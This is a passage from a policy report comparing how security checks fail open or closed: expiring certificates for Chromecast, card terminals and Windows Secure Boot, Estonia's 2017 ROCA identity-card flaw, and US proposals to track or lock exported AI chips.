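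Many sites share the same renewal software, however, so a fault there could affect them whichever authority they used. Portnoy and Warren (2026) report in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that nearly 50 million domains depend on one such program, Certbot. Heaton (2026), in *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February*, describes a test of how several programs handle the new 64-day certificates. Current versions of the main ones got their renewal date from Let's Encrypt and renewed around day 42, three weeks before expiry. But some older setups of another program, acme.sh, could renew after the certificate had expired. Their owners may believe that renewal is automatic and find out otherwise only when visitors see a warning.

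Let's Encrypt now lets a customer reuse a proof of domain control for 30 days. By 2028 it will cut this period to seven hours, so almost every renewal will depend on a new proof as well as a working certificate authority.

TWCA, one of the authorities that abstained in 2025, thought 47 days was too drastic. It warned that sites that failed to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted connections, for which browsers show a much less prominent warning than for an expired certificate. This would be the web's equivalent of the bypassed interlock at the Bayer plant. Phasing in short lifetimes over four years gives operators time to automate and lets the industry change the schedule if too many fail.

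As with chip licenses, short certificate lifetimes do not protect against a stolen authority key or a weakness in the signature method. In either case, browser makers have to stop trusting the authority's key, and they are now preparing to do so on a large scale. In early December 2026, American agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject any certificate that relies on a common type of authority key called P-256. Visitors will see a full-page warning instead of the site. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports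 that Mozilla is also moving away from the standard.

Hurst found that about 23 percent of all unexpired certificates were under such keys, most of them from Google's own certificate authority. If Chrome rejected these certificates today, they would stop working in the most widely used browser. But almost all will expire before the deadline, so most sites will switch at an ordinary renewal. The authorities still have to set up replacement keys in time, and browsers have to accept them. Chips with a built-in public key could not switch keys this way.

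## Devices that stopped and PCs that kept running when certificates expired

Website operators can usually replace an expired certificate within minutes, but device owners often can't, because only the manufacturer can supply a new one. Some of Google's Chromecasts stopped working in March 2025 when their certificate expired. When Microsoft's certificates for starting Windows PCs expired between June and October 2026, the PCs kept running, even those without replacement certificates.

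### The "untrusted" Chromecasts

A Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video or music chosen on a phone or computer. Google's apps first check that it is a genuine Google device. Each Chromecast holds a key from the factory, and a chain of certificates links that key to Google. For second-generation Chromecasts, a certificate in the middle of the chain was valid for only ten years. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) dates its expiry to March 9, 2025. Owners then saw a message that their device was "untrusted" and that outdated firmware might be the cause. The Chromecast Audio, a music-only model, failed too.

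Accounts differ on which side refused the connection. Cluley and CyberInsider (2025) say that Google's servers could no longer authenticate the devices. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) cites Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had analyzed the failure on Reddit, as saying that Google's apps rejected the Chromecast. Mensfeld (2025), a security researcher, also found that the phone or computer makes the check.

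The workarounds support Hebb and Mensfeld, because neither should have helped if a server had been making the decision. Some owners got through setup by changing their phone's date to before March 9, and Android users could start casting again by turning on a hidden setting that skips device authentication. The Chromecasts probably still worked, but the apps they depended on would not connect to them.

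Google may not have intended this. According to Android Authority, the certificate-checking code in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, ignored expiry dates until 2016. Whoever issued the ten-year certificates probably didn't expect any app to enforce the date. The 2016 change made the check fail closed on expiry instead of open, and nobody saw the effect for about nine years. First-generation Chromecasts kept working in 2025 because their certificate lasts 20 years.

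### Eight days, or eleven after a reset

Hebb thought Google could not fix the problem from its servers. He expected app updates to take a week or so and replacement certificates to take much longer, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast outage drags on, fix could be days to weeks away*.

Google found a quicker way to replace the certificate. On March 13 it began sending out new firmware. CyberInsider reports that a Reddit user who examined the file found only one significant change, a new certificate for the same key as the old one, valid until 2045. That key had signed each Chromecast's credentials, so those signatures remained valid and Google did not have to give every device a new key. Google (2025) declared the disruption fixed on March 17, eight days after the expiry. Its public updates never named the cause, but the contents of the firmware leave little doubt that it was the expired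 certificate.

Owners who had performed a factory reset had to wait longer. A reset is a common remedy for a faulty gadget, but it erases the Chromecast's network settings. To get back online, the device has to be set up again in the Google Home app, which rejected it because of the expired certificate. Without a connection, it could not download the firmware that contained the new certificate. Dataconomy's *Your Chromecast might work again* (2025) explains that these owners might first need a change to Google's own software. Google had warned people from the start not to reset their devices, but for many the warning came too late. Its updated app reached all users on March 20, eleven days after the expiry.

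Owners bore the burden of the outage. A contributor to Google's forum who supported hotels was responsible for thousands of Chromecasts, and CyberInsider mentions people who had already ordered competing products. The failed check did not benefit owners, since a Chromecast that was genuine on March 8 was still genuine on March 10. Hebb also warned that certificates for the Chromecast Ultra and Google Home would expire in March 2026, and the Google Home Mini's in January 2027.

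### German card terminals

On May 24, 2022, card terminals of one model, the Verifone H5000, stopped accepting payments across Germany. The Local (2022) reported that the terminals seemed unable to connect to the network operator, the company that passes payments on to the banks. After two attempts, they treated the payment as "not authorised." The terminals failed closed, which is a reasonable default for payments because a shop that accepts cards without authorization risks not getting paid.

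Hackaday's *Expired Certificate Causes German Payment Meltdown* (2022) attributed the H5000 failure to the expiry of a security certificate, stored on the device, for German transactions. Unzer's *H5000 Update*, a notice from the payment company to its merchants, blamed a "certificate error." Verifone denied that an expired certificate or a security breach was involved, and said the H5000's software had malfunctioned.

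Both sides could be partly right, because software can mishandle a certificate that is still valid. Unzer's wording, unlike Hackaday's, fits that explanation. Unzer had to replace the terminals and was well placed to know what was wrong with them, while Verifone had a commercial reason to deny that an expiry date had been overlooked. Neither company published enough technical detail to settle the question.

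The repair was slow whatever the cause. Verifone began releasing an update on the Friday, three days into the outage. Payone, a network operator, tested an early version and found it too unstable for general use, according to PTA IN LOVE's *„Keine Kartenzahlung möglich“*, an article on a German site for pharmacy staff. Payone also said that each terminal would have to be serviced in person. A later article, PTA IN LOVE's *Keine Kartenzahlung*, describes a Verifone repair package that had to restore a terminal's functions before the terminal could take the new software.

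PTA IN LOVE's *Wegen Störung* reports that merchants were also told not to unplug or restart the terminals. The article doesn't explain why, but an earlier failure suggests a reason. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) described card terminals that kept working after a certificate expired until somebody restarted them, which some merchants did every day. The company responsible could repair many of them in the shops but had to take others back to its repair facility.

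Some retailers replaced their terminals instead of repairing them. The supermarket chain Aldi Nord brought forward a planned replacement and began swapping its terminals over the first weekend. According to Hackaday, the H5000 had gone out of production years earlier, but merchants buying a terminal could still end up with one.

According to The Local, Verifone said thousands of terminals had failed, while a German banking association said the model made up a small proportion of those in use. The best figures on the damage come from a German Retail Association survey of 800 companies, which snabble's *H5000 & FallbackPOS* summarizes. The outage affected 22 percent of the companies, or about 176, and 70 percent of those went without the terminals for more than a week. Snabble sells backup checkout systems, so it has an interest in the subject.

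Some merchants could fall back on direct debit, in which the customer signs a slip and the shop collects the money from their account later. Benkelberg (2022), in a German payments journal, calls this slower and less secure, but thinks shops that had kept the option would feel vindicated. Verifone recommended direct debit only after about a week. Pharmacies also bought small mobile card readers, with fees of up to 2.75 percent on credit cards. The outage also made cash harder to get in rural areas with few bank branches, because many people there withdrew it at shop tills with their cards.

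### How Secure Boot decides what may start

Secure Boot is a feature of PC firmware that lets only trusted software run before the operating system. It protects against bootkits, which are malicious programs that start before Windows and can therefore hide from its defenses. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes four sets of keys and lists in the firmware:

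- The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, is at the top of the hierarchy.
- Key Enrollment Keys (KEKs) belong to Microsoft and sometimes the manufacturer. Anyone who holds one can change the two lists below.
- The allowed list, called DB, contains the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts.
- The forbidden list, called DBX, contains revoked certificates and programs.

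When the PC starts, the firmware checks the signature on each driver and boot program against the two lists. It checks the boot loader last, and the boot loader then verifies and starts Windows. If a program has no acceptable signature or is on the forbidden list, the firmware does not run it, so Secure Boot fails closed in these cases.

Microsoft employee Arden White explained in an online discussion that PC firmware ignores certificate expiry dates (Microsoft, 2026). Enforcing them would require trusting the PC's clock, and the Chromecast owners who changed the date on their phones showed how weak that protection can be.

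### The certificates that expired in 2026

Until recently, nearly every Windows PC relied on the same Microsoft certificates from 2011. A single expiry date could therefore affect PCs from every manufacturer, including models that Microsoft says date back to 2012.

| Certificate | Expired | What Microsoft used it to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24, 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
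| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27, 2026 | Other companies' boot loaders and firmware drivers |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19, 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates still start, run ordinary programs and install most Windows updates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) lists the updates they no longer receive, including new versions of the Windows boot manager, additions to the forbidden list and fixes for newly discovered flaws in the boot process. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, described the same outcome on October 24, after the last certificate had expired.

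PCs that have only the 2011 certificates do not get new protections. Microsoft stops signing new software with a certificate once it expires, and these PCs do not recognize signatures made with the new certificates. Everything Microsoft signed earlier still works.

That includes the update that installs the new certificates. In the same discussion, a user asked White about a "forgotten" computer switched on in December 2026 with only the old certificates. White confirmed that it could still install the replacements, because Microsoft had signed them with keys the computer already trusted.

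### An uncertain count

Microsoft began including the new certificates in Windows updates in May 2025, a little over a year before the first expiry. Its *Refreshing the root of trust* (February 2026) said that many PCs built since 2024, and almost all those shipped in 2025, already had them. Microsoft was vaguer about older machines. A notice from around June 2026, which itelio reproduced, said that many people and organizations had finished the update and others were close behind. It gave no numbers, so it is hard to say how many PCs passed the October deadline without the replacements.

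Some PCs were always likely to miss the new certificates. Windows 10 lost ordinary support in October 2025, and PCs that still run it receive the certificates only if their owners enrolled in extended updates. Some PCs first need new firmware from the manufacturer, which may no longer be available for older models. Microsoft also relies on diagnostic data to judge which machines can take the update safely, and a company's firewall may block that data. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) calls the automatic updates an assist rather than a guarantee and says that customers are ultimately responsible.

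An owner who misses the update may not notice for years. Microsoft planned to show the certificates' status in the Windows Security app, but the owner has little reason to look if the PC starts normally. Newer operating systems, hardware or other software that depends on Secure Boot may later fail to load. Microsoft calls the PC's condition a "degraded security state." The PC loses protection but keeps its full performance, whereas an AI chip in the kind of degraded mode that has been proposed would noticeably slow down.

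The update also made it possible for a factory reset to stop a PC from starting Windows. If a PC has switched to a boot manager signed with a 2023 certificate, resetting its firmware removes that certificate from the allowed list unless the manufacturer has updated the factory settings. Secure Boot then blocks Windows. As with the Chromecast, the reset makes matters worse by restoring a state from before the repair. But the PC's owner does not have to wait for the manufacturer, and can restore the certificate by starting the PC from a USB drive with a recovery program.

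### BlackLotus and the cost of revocation

Certificate expiry was fairly easy for Microsoft to manage because the firmware doesn't check expiry dates. But the firmware does enforce revocation, so a revoked boot program stops working immediately, even for honest owners who still need it.

BlackLotus, a bootkit that the security company ESET analyzed in March 2023, showed why revocation was necessary. It got past Secure Boot by bringing its own copy of an old Windows boot manager with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in newer versions in January 2022, but the old version's signature was still valid, so PCs would still run it. An attacker needed administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus. Once installed, it could disable several of Windows' defenses before they started.

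Microsoft released a fix for the Secure Boot bypass, CVE-2023-24932, in May 2023 but left the revocation switched off. A full revocation would block the attacker's copy of the old boot manager, but also old boot managers on installation disks, recovery drives, backups and company servers. A PC with an outdated boot manager would no longer start, and its recovery drive might not start either.

Microsoft eventually settled on revoking the whole Windows Production PCA 2011 certificate, since so many flawed boot managers carried signatures under it. The order of the steps matters:

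1. Add the 2023 certificate to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate.
3. Update recovery drives and other boot media.
4. Add the 2011 certificate to the forbidden list.

If the fourth step came before the second, the PC could not start Windows. Microsoft also warned that owners could not undo the revocation while Secure Boot was on, even by reformatting the disk, because the forbidden list is stored in the firmware.

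Microsoft first planned to enforce the revocation in early 2024 but postponed it more than once. It later said that enforcement would not begin before January 2026 and that it would give at least six months' notice. Until then, administrators could test the steps and apply them voluntarily. A PC whose owner did nothing could still start from old media, but it also remained open to attacks that used the old boot managers. This may have been a good tradeoff for home users, since few criminals have administrator access to any given PC, while many people eventually need a recovery drive.

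The firmware ignores the certificate's expiry date, so the old boot managers will still run after October 19, 2026, until the certificate is on the forbidden list. For the same reason, a thief who obtained one of Microsoft's 2011 signing keys could still use it against PCs that had not revoked the matching certificate.

### The August 2024 update

In August 2024, Microsoft issued another revocation, which stopped some lawful Linux systems from starting. Linux is an alternative operating system that some people install alongside Windows, choosing between the two at startup.

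The monthly update of August 13 contained a rule to block old Linux boot loaders with known flaws. The rule used a method called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which sets a minimum security version for each component. A boot loader below the minimum would no longer start. Setting minimum versions takes less space than listing every bad program, and the firmware can hold only a limited list.

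Microsoft had meant to leave dual-boot PCs alone, but its detection method missed some of them. On those PCs, Linux would not start, and the screen showed a message that "something has gone seriously wrong." Some Linux installation drives would not start either, so owners could not use them for repairs.

The usual workaround was to turn off Secure Boot in the firmware settings, start Linux, delete the new rule and turn Secure Boot on again. Microsoft left the rule out of its September update but did not release a permanent fix until May 2025, nine months after the failure. By then, users and Linux volunteers had done much of the repair work. Some owners probably left Secure Boot off, much as the operators at the Bayer plant bypassed interlocks that got in their way.

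Microsoft had good reason to act, because the flaws that the rule was meant to block were real and one had been public for about two years. It also tried to exempt the people most likely to be harmed, but it guessed wrong about how some owners had set up their machines, and that mistake was enough to lock them out of Linux.

### Repairs that don't need the failed check

| Event | Cost | Who bore it | When they noticed | Did the repair depend on the failed check? |
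|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromecast expiry, 2025 | No casting for up to 8 days, or 11 after a reset | Owners | Immediately | Only after a factory reset |
| H5000 failure, 2022 | No or few card payments, often for over a week | Shops and their customers | Immediately | Unclear, but many terminals needed work by hand |
| Secure Boot expiry, 2026 | Growing exposure to bootkits | Owners who missed the update | Perhaps never | No |
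| BlackLotus revocation, delayed from 2023 | Continued exposure to old boot managers | Owners who did not act | Perhaps never | No |
| Linux revocation, 2024 | Linux would not start | Some dual-boot owners | At the next start | Yes, unless they turned Secure Boot off |

The harms in the table are hard to compare because the outages have known dates and durations, while nobody knows how many attacks the expired certificates will make possible. Google had a fix for the Chromecast outage within days, largely because the failure was visible and customers were complaining, whereas Microsoft could postpone the BlackLotus revocation for years without much protest from home users.

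The length of the outages depended more on whether devices could receive a repair than on whether they failed open or closed. Most Chromecasts could still download new firmware even though the apps rejected them, because the download did not rely on the expired certificate. Chromecasts that had been reset could not get online without passing the certificate check, which they failed. PCs with expired certificates are the easiest to repair because they keep working and can install the new ones.

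This route may stop working for some PCs in 2027. A separate set of certificates, which PCs use to confirm that they are connecting to genuine Windows Update servers, expires on May 17 and June 19 of that year. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) says that PCs without recent updates will then stop receiving any updates from the service. Their owners will have to download the missing update manually or get it through their company's management tools. White's forgotten computer could repair itself if somebody switched it on in December 2026, but by July 2027 it would probably need a person's help.

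A governance chip could not copy Secure Boot in letting devices run after expiry, because a smuggler could then keep using a chip after its license lapsed. Microsoft can let PCs run because most owners want the missing protection and lose nothing by installing it. But the chip could copy the separate route for repairs. Petrie's firmware license allows for such a route, though a factory reset would have to preserve it. His embedded off-switch has no repair route if its signing keys are lost.

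## Estonia's flawed identity cards

Microsoft could put off revoking its old boot managers for years because few criminals were likely to attack any given home PC. Estonia could delay for only about two months in 2017, after researchers found that the chips in some 800,000 of its national identity cards had generated weak keys. The government left the cards working while engineers built a repair, then suspended nearly all of them at once, before most owners had installed the repair.

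### What the cards were for

Each card is a physical identity document that also holds two private keys, one for logging in to online services and one for signing. A signature made with the card has the same legal force as one on paper. Estonians used their cards for banking, health records, taxes and voting, and government offices used them to exchange documents. Nearly 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, according to *Küberturvalisus 2018* (2018), the annual review by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). For most of them, RIA no longer considered face-to-face checks and handwritten signatures an acceptable substitute.

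### A shortcut in making keys

The keys used RSA, a common method for signing and encryption. An RSA key pair begins with two secret prime numbers, p and q, each about 1,024 bits long on these cards. Their product, N, goes into the public key. Anyone who can recover p and q from N can compute the private key, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them if the primes are random.

Finding large random primes is slow on a small chip, and the manufacturer, Infineon, had taken a shortcut. By studying large numbers of keys, Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that every prime had the same form:

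p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

For keys of this length, M is the product of the first 126 primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a are secret. M is 961 bits long, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair. That leaves only about 63 bits for k. An attacker can guess a and then compute k with Coppersmith's algorithm. Trying every a would take about 2<sup>254</sup> guesses, which is far too many. But the researchers found they could replace M with a smaller number that divides it, which cut the guesses to about 2<sup>34</sup>, or 17 billion. The flaw became known as ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack."

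The researchers estimated that breaking one key on rented computers would cost at most about $40,000, and half that on average. RIA put the maximum at $80,000. An attacker who already owned the hardware would spend less than $1,000 on electricity. The attacker needed only the public key, not the card, and could then log in and sign as the cardholder.

The faulty software was in read-only memory, so nobody could correct it. Devices that used it had passed demanding security certifications. The flaw compromised the cards without causing an outage, so they kept working normally and their owners saw no sign of trouble.

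### Why the cards stayed on

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017. Estonia learned of it only on the evening of August 30, from one of the researchers. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, later claimed to have warned Estonia in June. According to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Estonian agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

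RIA confirmed the possible danger within a day. On September 4, the cabinet held an emergency session, and officials closed the public directory of card certificates so that attackers could not collect public keys from it. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas told the public about it the next day.

Closing the directory probably gave only limited protection. Nemec and colleagues had already used it to sample the keys of about a tenth of citizens, and more than half of those keys were weak. Others could have done the same before it closed. An attacker could also get a public key from a signed document, which normally includes the signer's certificate.

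The government left the cards working mainly because people had few alternatives. RIA expected that revoking the certificates would disrupt health services, tax filing, bill payments and work inside government. Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, did not have the flaw, but only slightly more than 100,000 people used it and many services did not accept it. Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year.

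The police board, which issues the cards, also told reporters that a theoretical flaw was not sufficient grounds for revocation, but that it would have to revoke all 750,000 or so cards if anyone cracked even one. The law, as Vaba Eesti Sõna describes it, seems to have allowed earlier action, because the board could revoke a certificate if there was reason to believe that somebody could use the private key without the holder's consent.

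The board's position also meant that anyone who knew the method and had $40,000 could have forced the state to shut down most of its digital identities by publicly cracking a single card.

Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that the problem was worse than politicians were admitting. Local elections with online voting were due in October, and Past and Virunurm, two RIA employees, wrote in slides that the card update "Will happen after elections." Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported a warning that an attacker who broke a tenth of the cards used in a national vote might be able to change the result.

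That would have been very hard to do in time. Nearly 186,000 people voted online, so a tenth of their cards would be about 18,600. The researchers estimated that breaking one key takes a single processor core about 70 years on average, so breaking one on each card would take about 1.3 million core-years. Hardly anyone could have done this in the few weeks before the vote, even with much more efficient equipment, and the researchers had not yet published their method. An attack on a few chosen people, such as a minister or a company director, was much more realistic.

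### A spare method on the card

Engineers could not fix the faulty software, so they switched the cards to elliptic curve cryptography, a different way of making keys and signatures that the chip also supported. Each card generated new keys with this method and then received new certificates. According to Cybernetica, the engineers chose the P-384 curve for the new keys mainly because operating systems and applications supported it well.

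Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had built to replace wrongly coded certificates. To use it, an owner needed a computer, a card reader and the latest software. About 18,000 of the affected cards were too old for remote updates, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*, so their owners had to visit a police service point.

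*ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts involved, describes the work as a race to finish before the researchers published their full paper on October 30. Testing of the remote update began on October 25, and owners renewed nearly 20,000 cards in six days.

### The suspension

On October 16, the researchers published a summary of their findings. The police board still saw no reason to suspend any certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. The government changed its mind when the full paper came out two weeks later. RIA's director general, Taimar Peterkop, said the paper showed that the flaw was easier to exploit than officials had believed. He added that software for exploiting the flaw was now available, although RIA did not know whether the software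 worked.

Meanwhile, the repair was going slowly. On October 31, the government invited all affected owners to update their cards, and the demand overloaded the system for two days. Only 15,000 people managed to update remotely on November 2, according to Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight*. At that rate, updating the roughly half a million cards that people used electronically would have taken more than a month.

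That evening, after a cabinet meeting of more than five hours, Ratas announced that the state would suspend the certificates at midnight the next day. RIA had said at 3 p.m. that nobody had proposed a suspension. ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight* reports that owners had renewed nearly 40,000 cards by then, about 5 percent of those affected. The suspension covered the remaining 760,000.

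The government then limited remote updates, from Friday noon until Monday morning, to people who needed the card every day at work, according to RIA's *From Friday noon remote updating will only be available to those who* (2017). Medicine, rescue services, the courts and law enforcement had priority. Postimees put this group at 35,000 people. At Thursday's rate, updating their cards would have taken a little over two days, roughly the time available. Everyone else could go to a police service point, many of which stayed open over the weekend.

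Health and social services had spent two months preparing for a shutdown, but an official statement quoted in PortSwigger's *Security flaw in card chips could make holders vulnerable to cybercrime* still warned that hospitals could be disrupted. People with suspended cards could not use them to log in to their banks. RIA reported that electronic use of the cards had not fallen by November 5, but that was a Sunday, less than two days after the suspension. Frequent users had probably renewed first, and about half a million older cards never had the flaw.

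Signatures made before the flaw became known remained valid, because Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp that people could use to prove when they had signed.

By November 6, owners had renewed 120,000 cards, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017). By the final deadline of March 31, 2018, they had renewed 494,000, including 354,000 remotely. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that this was 95 percent of the cards people used electronically. The state permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. About 30,000 of their owners had used them online at least once in the previous year, but most had not. RIA knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw.

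### Slovakia and Spain

Slovakia revoked 60,000 certificates on October 31, and their owners had to apply for new cards. Spain shut off the certificates on 17 million cards the next day. Both states acted before Estonia, but they had less to lose because their citizens could use the cards for far fewer services.

Estonia could suspend certificates instead of revoking them. This was an advantage because owners could renew a suspended certificate from home, but not a revoked one. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) calls Estonia unique in having both suspension and remote updates. Slovak hackers had meanwhile offered a reward for cracking the interior minister's card, though Peterkop said nobody had succeeded.

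### Would a worldwide chip lock have the same advantages?

Estonia could block the cards without having access to them. When someone logs in, the bank or agency checks whether the card's certificate is valid, so the state only had to change the status of 760,000 certificates. It could then restore service to each owner who renewed. A governance chip checks its own license, with no bank or agency involved, so the authority would have no similar way to stop thieves who could forge licenses.

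The repair also worked because the honest owners had the cards. An attacker could compute a copy of the old private key, but the new key came from the card, so each update ended the attacker's access. An attacker with a smuggled chip has the device and can refuse the update.

Lawful chip owners would still need a repair, which would require something like the card's backup cryptography. RIA acknowledges that Estonia would have suffered much more without that backup. A firmware license could switch to another signature method through an update. Petrie's embedded off-switch would need a second method built into thousands of security blocks, and a signal to switch methods that an attacker could neither forge nor block.

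Estonia had two months' warning because academics found the flaw and held back the details. Someone who found a similar flaw in a chip lock could instead sell it to smugglers or a hostile state. The manufacturer might not warn anyone either. Infineon knew about ROCA for almost seven months before Estonia found out.

A lack of known abuse would also be less reassuring with chips. An Estonian whose identity had been stolen might eventually notice a strange loan or contract, but a forged chip license has no comparable victim who might notice it.

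Some Estonians could also log in with Mobile-ID, which had 160,000 users by December 2017 and kept working because it used different keys. A data center could similarly move its work to accelerators with a different lock, if any were available, but none would be if all accelerators worldwide shared a single root of trust. Giving each chip a second, independent way to obtain permission would solve that problem for lawful owners, but a thief would then need to break only one of the two.

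Setting priorities would be harder too. Estonia knew who held each card and could contact doctors directly. A chip authority might know who bought an accelerator but not whether a hospital depended on it. After a compromise, it might not be able to trust what the chips reported about themselves. The ROCA flaw also affected security chips in PCs, including those in 10 of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues tested. Someone who broke the right key in one of these chips could forge an attestation. Replacing the chip alone was nearly impossible, so organizations had to replace the whole laptop. A chip authority facing such a flaw would have to rely on sales records and inspections to tell lawful chips from smuggled ones.

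Estonia also had one government that could decide for all the cards and had to answer to most of the people it cut off. Ratas publicly apologized to those who had tried and failed to update. Slovakia, Spain and Estonia each chose their own date and method, so a bad decision by one would not have disabled the others' cards. With a worldwide chip lock, either one government would have to decide for users in countries where it answers to nobody, or many governments would have to agree roughly as fast as Estonia's cabinet, which decided in one evening.

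## American proposals to track or disable exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on exported AI chips, would require tracking of advanced chips sold abroad but would not require a chip to stop working when the tracking fails. As of early December 2026, American policy therefore favors failing open. At least one of the bill's sponsors wants to make chips fail closed.

### The bill's route through Congress

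American law already requires a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced AI chips. The license covers the shipment, and the chip runs without any authorization check after it arrives.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His cosponsors included Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the effort new urgency.

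Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense legislation, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. The package also included one measure on chip sales to China and another on chipmaking equipment.

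Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on June 28, details rules for tracking chips. Negotiators may have changed or dropped these rules in the December 8 version of the defense bill, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on chip sales to China but does not mention tracking.

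### What counts as a "chip security mechanism"

The original bill of May 2025 defined a chip security mechanism only as a security measure in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The June 2026 amendment lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that all the chips are accounted for
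- location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals, or "pings," with a trusted server at a known place
- any other method that the Commerce Department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

An attestation here is a company's statement about its chips, not a chip's signed statement about itself.

The Commerce Department chooses among these and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so the pings would probably rely on software or firmware.

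Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits are not necessarily random, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. In one case described in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another, apparently to fool inspectors.

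### When a chip does not answer

Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act differ in how they treat a chip that stops responding. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have required an exporter to notify BIS only after receiving credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. A missed ping alone would probably not have triggered this requirement.

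The version that the committee approved in March 2026 was stricter. As Rehman quotes it, the Commerce Department had to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, though the rule had to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The June amendment keeps this wording but says that the rule "may include" the reporting requirement, so the department could choose to leave it out.

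None of these versions requires anyone to disable the chip. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing makes a device work only inside a permitted area.) This means the law cannot be read as an order to require kill switches, but it does not prohibit the department from requiring them.

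The amendment might leave room for mandatory operating licenses. It requires the department to study improved mechanisms within two years, including any method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and allows it to make them compulsory. A future administration could argue that an operating license is such a method. Chipmakers would probably reply that Congress mentioned kill switches because it did not want them.

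The bill's default is to fail open, with people enforcing the rules afterward. A chip that misses a ping keeps running while its exporter finds out why. If the exporter reports the missed ping, officials can investigate the companies that handled the chip, refuse them further licenses or bring charges. A missed ping can leave a record for someone to follow up, whereas the soft-fail checks in web browsers usually let a connection proceed after an unanswered query without notifying anyone.

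### Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips

In 2025 Foster suggested locking chips as well as tracking them. A chip without a valid license under the export controls would not start up, so a smuggler could not use it even if American officials had not found it.

He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review in November. The bill would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

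How well a license check prevents misuse depends largely on when it happens. If a chip needs permission only to start, a smuggler could start it lawfully, keep it powered and move its work elsewhere over the network, though physically moving the chip would normally mean switching it off. If it needs permission only to connect to other machines, it might still work alone. The licenses that Petrie and CNAS describe close these gaps by expiring while the chip is in use.

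Foster's two ideas could also be combined. An authority deciding whether to renew a chip's license would want to know where the chip was, and a ping could provide that information. After a bad result, the same location check would fail open under the Chip Security Act and fail closed under a licensing law.

### Why Nvidia and China object to kill switches

Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and backdoors in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in off-switch would give hackers and hostile states a permanent weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished an off-switch from optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature that locates a lost phone.

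Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

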